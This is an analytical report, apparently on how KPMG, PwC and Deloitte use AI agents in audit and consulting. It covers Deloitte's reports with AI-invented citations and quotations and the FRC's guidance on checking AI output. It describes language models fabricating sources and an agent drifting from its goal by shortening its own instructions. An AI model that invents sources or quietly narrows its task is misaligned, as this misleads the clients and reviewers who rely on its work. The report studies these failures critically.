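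*U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* (Ho, 2021) reported that the PCAOB fined the firm $450,000 in 2021 after its auditors cheated on internal tests, so AI did not create this problem. But AI makes such cheating easier. The 28 cases are only the ones KPMG caught, and we cannot calculate a rate of cheating from them without knowing how many people took the tests.

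The case makes course completion weaker evidence that staff can supervise AI. KPMG relies on staff to check what agents produce and trains them to do it, but passing a course shows little about their ability if AI answered the questions. Monitoring worked better here, finding the breach within about a month because uploading a file leaves a trace. It may not catch careless review, since a reviewer who only glances at an agent's workpaper before approving it may leave the same record as one who reads it closely.

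### How cautious is KPMG?

KPMG adopted agents early. It moved from prototypes to agents in its audit platform in about half a year, and its agents were testing expenses before EY's could search an audit file. KPMG has promised both Copilot and Claude to everyone in its network, but its strongest figures for actual use come from the US firm.

KPMG has also let agents do more before a person checks them. The expense agent completes a whole test and drafts the workpaper, and in the newest version of Clara, agents coordinate one another. KPMG offsets some of this risk by expanding in stages and keeping regulators informed. For Gemini agents, it appears to rely more on limits on the data they can reach and on the judgement of whoever built them.

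In 2024 Chandrasekaran wanted KPMG to understand what its agents did before it put any into production. A laboratory could do this for a handful of prototypes, but it is much harder for hundreds of agents that employees built in two weeks. KPMG now plans to make building agents even easier. Serafi expects that within a year or two client-facing staff will create their own tools on Digital Gateway without going through a technology team, and that those who make the most of it will get more access.

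## PwC moves fast in consulting and more slowly in audit

PwC has been quick to put AI agents into its clients' businesses and slower to put them into its own audits. In March 2025 it launched agent OS, a system for connecting and managing agents, and some clients were already using agents with its help. Seven months later its Australian firm announced that it was piloting a new audit platform with five clients. The Australian firm does not expect to have all its audit clients on the platform until 2028.

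### Connecting agents from different suppliers

A large company may have one agent in its sales software, another in its accounting system and a third that its own programmers built. These agents often can't pass work to one another. PwC's Agent OS links them, whoever made them. Wood (2025), in *PwC launches AI agent operating system to revolutionize AI workflows for enterprises*, says it can connect systems from suppliers including Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP.

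In PwC's Agent OS, a user drags agents into a workflow and describes in ordinary language when one should hand over to the next. A finished workflow can become a single step in a larger one, as Smith (2025) explains in *PwC's Agent OS Provides Orchestration, Oversight of Multi-Vendor Agent Deployments*. PwC also supplies ready-made agents, including one that picks out key terms in contracts and one that drafts financial reports.

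Suppose the pump maker hires PwC as a consultant and another firm as its auditor. PwC could set up a workflow in which one agent reads each customer's order, another finds the delivery terms in the contract and a third drafts the accounting entry. If the second agent misreads the terms, the £48,000 sale may go into the wrong year. But the pump maker's finance team or its auditor can still catch the mistake.

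Wood's launch announcement mixes forecasts for hypothetical companies with results from real, unnamed clients. In the forecasts, a manufacturer could cut supply delays by an estimated 40%, and a bank could cut manual review by 70%. Among the real clients, a technology company reduced phone time in its contact centre by nearly 25%, and a hospitality company cut some review times by up to 94%.

### What the figure of 25,000 agents counts

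The newsletter Agent Pulse reported that PwC had 25,000 agents in "client operations" at the end of 2025, the largest number linked to agent OS. That wording suggests the agents carry out tasks in clients' businesses and are not tools for PwC's staff, so the figure can't be compared with the 700 agents that KPMG's US employees built for themselves.

The figure of 25,000 agents is plausible but poorly supported. According to Smith, PwC's clients each ran from five to hundreds of agents in April 2025. If each ran 100, 250 clients would account for 25,000. PwC also uses agents to run some clients' operations. In Millward (2026), *How Solution Providers Are Putting AI Agents To Work*, Patrick Pugh, who leads PwC's alliances, calls this growing business "managed service 2.0". But PwC does not appear to have published the 25,000 figure itself. McKinsey gives the same number for its own agents,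 so the newsletter's figure may be McKinsey's, attributed to PwC by mistake.

PwC's own counts are smaller and measure different things. Wood counted over 250 agents inside the firm in March 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated that figure in June and added more than 12,000 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. In October PwC (2025) again announced "over 250" agents, but these were client products developed with Google Cloud. After winning an industry award in 2026, PwC said it had deployed "thousands of agents across its business".

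| Figure | Date | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 250 | March 2025 | Agents doing specific tasks inside PwC | Unclear; some may work on client engagements |
| Over 12,000 | June 2025 | Custom GPTs inside PwC | None |
| Over 250 | October 2025 | Ready-made agents on offer to clients | None |
| 25,000 | End of 2025 | Agents in client operations, according to a newsletter | Agents inside client work, if correct |
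| "Thousands" | 2026 | Agents across PwC's business | Unclear |

### Claude for consultants and finance departments

In May 2026, PwC expanded its alliance with Anthropic (PwC, 2026). It said it would give staff Claude Code, which writes and changes software, and Claude Cowork, which works inside spreadsheets, documents and presentations. US teams would get both tools first. PwC planned to extend Claude later to its whole network of more than 364,000 people but set no date.

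PwC also plans to train 30,000 people in its US firm on Claude and certify them. This certification applies to people, whereas in audit the term usually means that the firm has approved a tool for a particular use.

Claude was already available in ChatPwC, the firm's internal assistant, and three small teams were using it on client work in finance, supply chains and deals. The wider alliance's main areas are building software, handling deals and redesigning departments such as finance and human resources, and audit is not among them.

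The most ambitious part is a new finance practice. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology, execute deals* (2026) describes it as PwC's first standalone business unit built on Anthropic's technology. The practice may help a client's finance department with one task or redesign the whole department. PwC first tried Claude on its own journal entries, annual planning and analysis of why results differ from budgets. PwC has also been helping Anthropic's finance department expand its operations, controls and international payroll. Anthropic is therefore PwC's supplier, partner and client, which is a reason to seek outside evidence for either company's claims about the results.

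PwC's consulting business works with more than one supplier. In *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents*, Crosdale (2026) reported in June that PwC was working with OpenAI on agents for finance tasks from contracts to forecasts. On 30 November, PwC (2026) announced a three-year agreement with Amazon's cloud business.

### From ten weeks to ten days

PwC's most striking claim for Claude is that it shortened insurance underwriting cycles from ten weeks to ten days, which made some new lines of business worthwhile. Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure a risk and at what price. According to SiliconANGLE's *PwC expands Anthropic alliance, will train 30,000 staff on Claude* (2026), the result comes from one unnamed client.

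PwC did not say how many cases it had timed, or whether ten weeks was the average or an unusually slow case. The client may have changed its process in other ways at the same time. Faster decisions also aren't necessarily better, and an insurer may not find out for years that it has been charging too little.

PwC also said clients across these projects reported "delivery improvements of up to 70%". Neither company defined the figure, though Anthropic once describes it as a cut in delivery times. But going from ten weeks to ten days is a cut of 86%, or 80% in working days, so the 70% probably measures something else, perhaps how quickly PwC completes its projects.

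PwC restarted a stalled human resources project and had a prototype in a week and a full application in less than two months. The application now handles thousands of transactions a day. Another project, to modernise old mainframe software, turned out to be four times larger than planned. PwC said that project was "tracking on time and under budget", so it was still unfinished. These examples are reasonable evidence that clients use what PwC builds with Claude, but weak evidence of how much they gain.

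### A new platform for whole audits

PwC is spending $1 billion on its Next Generation Audit project. In October 2025 the US firm showed reporters eight of its tools, some in use and others still in pilots, according to CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's 'next generation' audit* (2025). One, ChatNational, answers questions about accounting and auditing rules. Another, Evidence Match, compares two sets of records so auditors can focus on the differences. In the pump maker's audit, it could compare the invoice with the shipping record and leave the auditor to investigate the January date.

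A month earlier, the US firm had launched two tools that collect and prepare clients' data, according to *PwC Launches New AI-Enabled Tools to Help Enhance Audit Quality* (Bramwell, 2025). By April 2026, tools that could read only PDFs six months before could handle 30 types of data, said Shawn Panson, who leads the US firm's audit transformation.

At the October briefing, Panson hoped to have an end-to-end audit process with AI built in for "calendar 2026 audits". Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year* reported that the tools would cover every stage from planning to the review of the accounts. Auditors usually finish their work on December accounts early the next year, so it is too soon to know whether PwC has met this target. A modest tool at each stage would be enough to meet the target, as with EY's claim about every phase of the audit.

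The Australian pilot goes further, with agents that would work together to assess risks, design the audit plan, and test both balances and controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud, according to PwC Australia (2025). Accounting Times' *PwC Australia rolls out pilot program for AI-assisted full audits* (2025) used "full" to describe audits that examine every transaction instead of a sample. The platform is also meant to cover the audit from start to finish.

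An agent can test every transaction only if there are good records for all of them. Will Bible, who leads digital audit products at Deloitte, has pointed out that complete sets of reliable outside evidence are rare. The pump maker's ledger may list all its sales, but if the haulier keeps some delivery notes on paper, an agent can't check every sale against a delivery note.

PwC Australia's pilot reaches the third level of deployment, agents inside client work. The firm did not say whether teams would repeat the agents' tests by hand, so the pilot may not reach reliance. PwC does not appear to have published any results from the five audits.

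### What stays with the auditors

*PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, 2026) describes a firm that, by September 2026, was increasing its use of AI while trying to keep it under control. PwC's main limit, set out in *Experience beyond numbers*, is that its professionals make "every judgment, conclusion, and signoff". Auditors direct and review the work of its tools, which carry forward information from the previous year, prepare data, check supporting schedules, and flag mismatches and unusual trends.

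It can be hard to separate the agent's work from the auditor's judgement. In Australia, agents help assess risks and design the audit plan, and both tasks involve judgement. An auditor still has to approve the plan, but may not think of a risk that the agent left out. PwC will need experienced people to notice such gaps, even as its US firm hires fewer junior accountants (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*).

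In April 2026, Panson told a PCAOB advisory group how PwC monitors its tools. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* reports that PwC builds its own agents, controls the data that goes into them and runs many pilots before releasing them. Unlike ordinary software, which gives the same answer each time, an AI model may answer differently when the context or wording changes, so PwC runs a set of measurements every day and staff can look up what a tool did at any earlier point. The firm also tells the PCAOB when it uses AI tools in audits.

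PwC measures different tools in different ways. Jennifer Kosar, who leads AI in the US audit business, said accuracy matters for Evidence Match, where the answer is yes or no. For many other tools, PwC pays more attention to whether they are helpful or speed up the work. Kosar and Panson gave no error rates and did not say how many errors would lead PwC to withdraw a tool.

PwC is more relaxed about agents changing in consulting than in audit. It says agent OS can find and correct defects automatically and help agents improve through real use. On its Australian audit platform, PwC tests each new capability and then releases it in stages. This is slower, but an agent that changes during an audit may no longer behave as it did when the firm tested it.

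### Do the rules hold audit back?

Audit rules are an obvious explanation for the difference in speed. PwC Australia says it takes local and regional rules into account as it releases the platform. Panson has also suggested that regulators develop frameworks to explain what "auditable" means for an AI tool. Uncertainty about that can delay a firm even when no rule forbids what it wants to do.

But while the FRC's March 2026 guidance calls for human review, as ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* stresses, it doesn't limit how many audits can use agents. PwC and Deloitte were already adopting agents when the guidance appeared, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). In the US, the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, admitted that "the firms are ahead of us".

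US accountants' guidance also deals with how to use AI safely. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a warning that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen their controls and supervision. The rules can therefore explain why PwC tests, monitors and reviews its agents, but not why the Australian pilot has only five clients.

### Do audit mistakes cost more?

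The consequences of mistakes are a better explanation, though harder to prove. In the pump maker's consulting workflow, the auditor was a last check. If the auditor's own agent approves the misdated sale, there may be nobody left to catch the error before investors read the accounts.

The Accounting Today opinion piece *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* calls accounting the first profession where law and regulation define the consequences of AI errors. Matthew Beevers, an audit partner at the rival firm RSM, warned in Accounting Times that inaccuracy in an audit "can have serious repercussions".

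However, PwC's Claude finance practice is starting with banking, insurance and healthcare, where mistakes can be very expensive, so the firm is not avoiding risky work in general. It may be more cautious in audit because it bears more of the responsibility for mistakes there. A consulting client usually decides whether to act on the result and bears much of the loss, while PwC signs the audit opinion in its own name. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the rules that hold the partner responsible are part of what makes an audit mistake expensive. PwC has not published figures that compare the cost of errors in the two businesses.

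PwC gives more practical reasons for its approach. Kyle Maryanski, head of Next Generation Audit, said that releasing tools in phases lets the firm benefit from each one immediately, and that a global platform should make audits more consistent between countries. Kosar said AI systems take considerable expertise to build, test and monitor. In MYCPE ONE's *The secret behind PwC's 2026 AI Audit Plan* (2025), Kosar argued for keeping AI models in-house to protect client data and the auditor's independence.

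These reasons suggest that audit also moves more slowly because an audit platform has to work for many clients under different national rules, while a consulting project has to work for only one client. But PwC does not accept that it is slow. Sue Horlin, who leads its Australian audit business, said the firm was "moving at pace".

Auditor independence could also limit how PwC sells the platform. PwC Australia promises its audit clients insights that match their business priorities. In November 2026 the FRC warned UK audit firms not to overhype AI to sell additional services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

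### PwC on the three measures of caution

PwC adopted agents early in both consulting and audit. Its US auditors were using them by October 2025, before EY's were, and Bloomberg Tax's *PwC Looks to Suite of New AI Tools to Transform Corporate Audits* (2025) reported that they had access to a suite of new AI tools at that time. PwC's slower pace in audit therefore applies more to its move to a complete AI audit platform than to its first use of agents.

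PwC's consulting and audit businesses differ most in how widely the technology is spread. PwC promises Claude to its whole network and sells agents to clients in many industries, but it announced the Australian platform with only five audit clients. The consulting figures are mostly plans and unclear counts, so the actual difference may be smaller than it appears.

PwC looks the least cautious about how much it lets audit agents do before a person checks their work. EY's first audit agents assigned tasks and searched files, and KPMG's expense agent carried out one kind of test. PwC's Australian agents help plan the audit as well as test the accounts. In consulting, the amount of checking depends partly on the workflow each client chooses. PwC's main protection in Australia is that the pilot is small, so a badly designed agent can affect only five audits. It will lose that protection by 2028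 if it moves every audit client to the platform as planned.

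## Deloitte gives AI to all staff while repairing its mistakes

In October 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 people across its network, seven months before KPMG and PwC announced similar deals. On the same day, its Australian firm confirmed that it would refund part of the A$439,000 the Australian government had paid for a report on the welfare system, according to Morris in *Deloitte Accelerates Claude Expansion Amid Government Refund Controversy*. Deloitte's staff had used AI tools to finish the report's references, and some of the cited sources did not exist.

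Many of the letters between Deloitte and the government are now public, and they show in unusual detail how checks on AI can fail at a Big Four firm.

### The books that nobody had written

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract called this an independent assurance review, but it was consulting work, not an audit of accounts. The department agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with one AI tool, which was based on ChatGPT and ran in the department's own cloud account.

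The errors came from work done at the end of the project. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, for "publishing related tasks" at that stage. The team gave the tools its list of sources and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the right style. It also had them shorten a summary of a court case.

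When a language model completes a citation, it fills the gaps with words likely to fit. If a draft note gives only a surname and a topic, the model can supply a title, publisher and page numbers that look right but belong to no real book. This probably happened here, but Deloitte did not include the prompts in its letter or explain which tool made which mistake.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the report came out in 2025. He first noticed a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, on a subject that seemed outside her field. He told Newsday that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors in all.

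The *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four doubtful sources on 22 August. Five days later it raised a more serious problem. The report quoted a federal judge in a case about "robo-debt", an earlier government scheme that used automated calculations to reclaim money from people on welfare. The judge's order contained neither the quoted words nor the paragraphs cited for them. In three places, the report also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

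### What Deloitte disclosed, and when

On 8 September the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) complained to Deloitte that nobody had told it AI caused the errors. Deloitte had already told the Department of Finance that its client knew the cause. Deloitte withdrew that claim four days later, in a letter quoted in HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The table shows how Deloitte's account changed during 2025.

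| Date | Deloitte's account | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | The errors are only in the footnotes and reference list | The invented quotation was in the main text, and Deloitte did not mention AI |
| 2 September | Staff used MyAssist and ChatGPT, and the client knew the cause | The client did not know that AI was the cause |
| 12 September | The client had not been told about AI | This corrected the letter of 2 September |
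| 26 September | The revised report records the use of an AI tool | It records the tool approved for analysing code, not the use of AI for citations |
| 14 October | Staff did not follow the proper review and oversight processes | Deloitte did not specify which checks had failed |

The disclosure in the revised report is easy to misread because it covers only the AI use that the client had approved. It does not mention that staff had also used AI on the references. Fortune (2025) correctly reported that Deloitte had admitted using Azure OpenAI to help create the report, but that admission referred to the approved use.

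At the department's request, Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, which was about 22% of the total. The department cited the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. In December officials said they might seek more money if Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). By then the responsible partner was leaving, and the department's head believed that Deloitte had disciplined some staff. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the government was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

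### How an invented source passes review

The person who ran the tools had the best chance of catching the invented books. The team had supplied its full list of sources, so if that list was sound, comparing it with the output would have exposed any invented titles. Deloitte said it had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against source material. Its reviewers corrected some errors before the report went out but missed others.

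More senior reviewers usually check whether the argument holds and whether the recommendations follow from it. A footnote with a publisher and page numbers suggests that somebody has already read the book, so a busy manager spends the time on the reasoning. This was fairly safe before AI, because a tired junior might copy a page number wrongly but would rarely cite a book that did not exist.

The client checked the references too. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report, an official emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). Nine were about broken web links and three about page numbers. The invented books passed this check because their footnotes contained no links, so someone would have had to look for the books to discover that they didn't exist.

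Expert reviewers in science also miss invented citations. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined more than 4,000 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading meeting for AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero found invented citations in at least 53 papers, each of which had gone to three or more reviewers. That is only about 1% of the papers, and we don't know how many invented citations the reviewers caught. But another reviewer is unlikely to help much if they also assume that the sources exist.

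Even a real source may not support the claim it follows. In its first list of corrections, Deloitte replaced an invented book cited in six footnotes. Each footnote had cited different pages, but Deloitte changed all six to cite the same chapter of a real book, without page numbers. It also replaced an invented article about behaviour in the welfare system with the same author's real article about the office of Australia's information commissioner.

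Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors and that two academics doubted whether their work was relevant to it. Rudge complained that five or more real references sometimes replaced a single false one. Deloitte insisted that its findings were unaffected, but if the team had based its claims on real reading, it should have been able to name the right source quickly. Searching for support afterwards will usually turn up something, whether or not the claim is sound. The page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the report needed further corrections in February 2026.

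An audit agent could make a similar mistake with the pump maker's sales by marking a sale as clean in its workpaper and citing a shipping record that is not in the file. A reviewer who opens only the three exceptions would miss this. Audit has an advantage here because the documents should already be in the file, so ordinary software can confirm that each one exists. Someone still has to read the shipping record to see that the pumps left in January.

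### More reports with missing sources

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with its 526-page plan for staffing the health service in Newfoundland and Labrador, for which the province paid nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or could not be found. The plan used one to support a claim that paying staff to stay saves money. Martha MacLeod, named as an author of that paper, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

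Deloitte Canada responded much as the Australian firm had. It stood by its recommendations and said AI had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The case suggests that more than one team had this weakness. It doesn't show that Deloitte failed to learn from the Australian scandal, because the province published the healthcare plan in May 2025, before the Australian report was finished.

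A resident complained to the province's accountancy body, which at first decided to investigate. In May 2026 it concluded that it could not (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). The province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the body. Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm, had taken no part. The professional rules that protect clients therefore depend on which company signed the contract, though clients may not distinguish between the two. An audit is different because a licensed firm must answer to the profession for it, whatever tools it used.

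The other three firms have also published invented or false material:

- **EY:** A 2025 report by EY's Canadian firm on fraud in customer loyalty schemes had 16 faulty citations out of 27, according to an investigation covered in Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. The report credited two partners and a senior manager. AB magazine reported that EY recalled it in May 2026.
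- **KPMG:** A report on AI agents from October 2025 made false claims about how UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations used AI. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) gives the number of accurate citations as five out of 45.
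- **PwC:** Four reports from its Middle East firm, published between 2024 and 2026, contained fake footnotes and claims that nobody could verify, according to OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). The evidence here is weaker, because the OECD labels its own summary as AI-generated.

GPTZero, which found the errors in all three cases, has a commercial reason to look for such reports and publicise them, and the examples it chose don't show how common the problem is. The reports were marketing material that no client had ordered, so they may have had a lighter review than paid work. But invented material can spread from marketing into other work. According to Information Age, GPTZero traced a statistic that EY had credited to a McKinsey report to an obscure blog post. The McKinsey report did not exist, but a consultant could now cite EY for the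 number.

### Why the audit division got an email about ChatGPT

In February 2026, Deloitte Australia ordered its auditors to stop uploading confidential data to ChatGPT and similar services, according to *Deloitte Australia Bans Staff from Using ChatGPT Over Data Leak Fears* (Tadros, 2026). In an email to the whole audit division, Deloitte described the division as "considerably out of step with the rest of the firm" in protecting information. It also told staff to stop sending client and company files to their personal email accounts.

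The ban covered only putting confidential data into public AI tools, although the headline implied a ban on all use of AI. Deloitte warned that the practice could leak data and damage its relationships with clients. The firm singled out auditors, so the strict rules of audit had evidently not made all of them careful.

Accountants have a professional duty not to reveal what they learn about a client unless the client agrees or the law allows or requires it. Auditors see especially sensitive material, such as a listed company's unpublished results, which could move its share price. Clients give auditors this material because the audit can't happen without it, and they expect the firm to control who sees it.

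Suppose a junior copies the pump maker's contracts into a personal ChatGPT account to find the delivery terms. Even if the answer is correct, the junior may have broken the duty of confidentiality. The contracts are now on the systems of a company that has no agreement about them with either the pump maker or the audit firm. Depending on the account's settings, that company may keep the text or use it to train later models. The audit firm probably has no record of the upload, so it can't ask for the contracts to be deleted or warn the client.

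A firm can avoid much of this by licensing one tool. The contract can specify where the data goes, how long the supplier keeps it and whether anyone may train a model on it. The firm can also limit access and keep a log. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it runs MyAssist in a private cloud so that outsiders cannot see what staff type or what the tool replies. Agents that staff install themselves are a greater risk, because an agent may send out files that nobody chose to share.

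An AI tool can still invent sources when it runs on a private server. MyAssist was private and approved for staff, yet it was one of the two tools that the Australian team used on its faulty references. A firm therefore needs separate controls for what goes into a tool and what comes out.

A ban also works better when the approved tool is good enough. In a Deloitte survey of UK workers, almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). The survey covered workers in general, not Deloitte's own auditors, and people may not admit to breaking rules. But it suggests that one practical reason to give everyone a licensed assistant is to make staff less tempted to use their own.

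### Claude for everyone, and agents for clients

Anthropic's announcement, *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network*, called the deal its largest enterprise deployment to that point. It put Deloitte's workforce at about 460,000, so the offer covered essentially all staff. Deloitte also planned versions of Claude for particular jobs, such as accountant or software developer, and a central team of specialists to help move projects from trial to everyday use.

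The 470,000 total counts people with access. The two companies did not give a date for completing the rollout or a figure for regular use. KPMG's study of its back-office staff showed that regular users can be far from skilled.

Deloitte and Anthropic also planned to train and certify 15,000 people, about 3% of the workforce, to help introduce Claude inside Deloitte and across its network. That is a useful skill, but a different one from spotting false footnotes, which the Australian team had already been trained to do.

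Separately, Deloitte's US firm launched Zora AI, a suite of ready-made agents, in 2025. Soon afterwards Deloitte announced a Global Agentic Network to build agents for clients on software from several suppliers, according to Accounting Today's *Deloitte rolls out connected ecosystem for AI agents*. The network resembles PwC's agent OS business more than an audit tool. It is meant to draw on all of Deloitte's businesses, including audit and tax, but mainly to automate clients' operations.

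Deloitte is adding agents to Omnia, the platform it uses for audits worldwide. If these agents can access the audit file directly, as EY's can in Canvas, auditors have less reason to upload a contract to a chatbot. Without a count of the audits that use the agents, or a list of the tests they perform, it is hard to place Omnia above the third level of deployment.

### Did the mistakes slow Deloitte down?

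There is little sign that the mistakes slowed Deloitte's adoption of AI. Deloitte announced the Claude deal while the refund was in the news, although it must have negotiated the deal earlier. The refund was worth about US$63,000, by CFO Dive's conversion, which Deloitte's advisory business earns in less than a minute.

Deloitte's government clients mostly added conditions instead of leaving. Canada's federal government kept a C$1.1 million contract with the firm and pointed to its terms on AI use, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. Newfoundland and Labrador changed its policy on disclosing AI in work it buys. Australian officials told the big firms they would have to disclose where they had used generative AI on government contracts.

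The clearest slowdown inside Deloitte was in repairing the faulty report. The firm told officials that it had used no AI to review the report. Its chief risk officer directed the review, and staff checked the references by hand. Such a review is far too expensive to do for every report, and this one still missed errors that the academics found.

Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, argued that the departure of one partner would not change the firm's culture. In October 2025, the Department of Finance asked how Deloitte knew that the same thing had not happened on other projects. To answer, the firm would need to know which teams had used AI, what they had used it for, and who had checked the results. A licensed tool with good logs could help show which teams used AI and for what. As with KPMG's monitoring, the logs would be less useful for showing how carefully someone had checked the results.

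The scandal may still have delayed individual projects or made partners more careful, which would not show in announcements. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) promised only that "appropriate actions" were under way. The public record shows more rules about how staff and suppliers may use AI, but no reduction in how many people have it.

### Strict rules, uneven practice

Deloitte adopted AI early. Its Australian team was using AI on client work before the middle of 2025, and the network promised Claude to all staff well before KPMG or PwC did. It has no clear lead in agents, which it introduced at about the same time as its rivals. It has gone furthest in how many people it reaches, measured by access rather than use.

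It is harder to judge how much the AI does before a person checks its work. Deloitte's rules were cautious. It told staff to check every AI output against the source, and its policy was to tell clients when it used AI. The team asked the client before using AI on the code, but did not tell the client that it had used AI for the citations. Its check of the AI output was too weak to catch the invented books.

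The tools in Australia were assistants that a person prompted for each task. The team still relied on their output without repeating the work, which is close to the fourth level of deployment, though apparently nobody planned it. An agent in Omnia would perform fixed tasks and might be better tested, but it would also produce far more material to check. Deloitte's caution in audit will depend on whether reviewers have time to open the sources behind work that already looks finished.

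## What audit regulators ask before an agent's work can be relied on

Deloitte's reviewers in Australia missed references to invented books because the footnotes looked finished. An AI agent that tests a client's sales can make an equally convincing mistake, and investors may then rely on the result. The FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI sets out how firms can guard against such mistakes. The law firm RPC describes the guidance as non-prescriptive in its article *The risks and rewards of AI*. The FRC developed it with a working group that includes eight audit firms, and wrote it mainly for the central teams that build AI tools, according to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*.

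### Three ways an AI tool can damage an audit

The most obvious risk is deficient output, the FRC's term for a wrong or incomplete answer from the tool. Language models can invent, omit or distort facts, reason badly or contradict themselves. The FRC does not think firms can eliminate this risk.

People can also cause bad output by asking for the wrong thing. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor has a tool assess a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results. Nobody tells the tool to look for a weakness that several controls share, so it may rate the controls too highly overall even if it assessed each one correctly.

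Agents add another problem, because each step builds on the one before. A small early error can grow, and repeated processing can change the meaning of information even when every part works as designed. The FRC describes how an agent may shorten its own instructions to save space and gradually drift from its goal. Suppose an agent has to test whether the pump maker's late-December sales belong in this year's accounts. After shortening its instructions several times, it might check only that each sale has an invoice and a shipping record. The £48,000 sale would pass because it has both.

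Even a correct answer can do harm if the auditor misunderstands it, which the FRC calls misuse of output. Its example is a tool that looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises the parts it finds. An auditor might mistake this for a summary of the whole contracts and not check whether the contracts commit the company to other costs that belong in the accounts.

The third risk is that the firm's own audit method may permit uses of AI that break the auditing standards. An agent can test every sale instead of a sample, but its result for each sale may be less conclusive than a manual check. The FRC says it may be impossible to compare the two numerically. It does not require the new test to be as persuasive as the old one, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what the test proves and the audit as a whole meets the standards. A firm could therefore tell its auditors to rely too much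 on an agent, even if the agent is accurate and the auditors are careful.

### Four safeguards, in different amounts

The FRC groups the safeguards against deficient output into four kinds:

- **Design:** The builders can split a job into small steps, make the tool cite a source for each statement, and leave arithmetic to ordinary software. A second language model can review the first one's work. Fixed rules can set when an agent must stop and ask a person.
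- **Certification:** Before approving a tool, the firm tests it on normal cases, unusual ones and known weak spots.
- **Staff training and rules:** Auditors learn when to use the tool and how it tends to fail. The firm may also make them use prompts that specialists wrote and tested.
- **Human review:** A competent person checks the finished output. With an agent, someone may also check its work partway through, at control points. Reviewers have to watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine produced it.

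A firm may need some of each for every tool, but more of one can justify less of another. If a tool does well in testing and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm can't test those prompts in advance, so the review may need to be more thorough.

In the first of the guidance's two worked examples, a hypothetical firm uses a tool to summarise a year of board minutes. The tool labels each passage, summarises every meeting, looks for themes across the year and merges the results, citing the labels. The auditor must still read the minutes, so the firm can approve the tool even though it makes some mistakes, but this also limits how much time the tool can save. The main benefit is that the auditor knows where to read more closely.

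The second example is the contract-scoring tool mentioned earlier. Since nobody rechecks its scores one by one, more of the assurance has to come from its design and testing. The firm tests each prompt separately, tries contracts from different industries, and includes deliberately ambiguous ones to check whether the tool asks for help. Auditors consider only whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, but they must also watch for signs that the tool has missed risky contracts.

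The FRC says the contract tool's test results are a good guide to how it will do on real audits, because people rarely intervene in its work. That holds only if the test contracts resemble the client's. A tool that did well on standard supply agreements may do much worse at a company whose sales terms are scattered across old emails.

### Approval covers one use at a time

The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. Suppose a firm has approved an agent to match invoices to shipping records, and a manager wants it to search the same client's contracts for unusual refund terms. The firm would need to certify the agent for that use too, because nobody has tested it on that task.

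The firm can decide how broadly to define a use. It could approve the agent for "testing sales documents", which would cover both jobs. But it would then have to test a wider range of cases to reach the same confidence, so one broad approval may not take less work than two narrow ones.

This system suits a narrow tool such as KPMG's expense agent, but it is much harder to apply to a general model like Claude, which has no fixed list of uses. A network can give 276,000 people access to a model under one contract, but to use it for audit evidence, a firm would need to approve it separately for each kind of test. The system is even harder to apply to agents that staff build themselves, because their prompts didn't exist when the central team did its testing. This is probably one reason why the largest AI rollouts are measured by the number of people with access, while the agents that test a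 client's accounts do a few set jobs.

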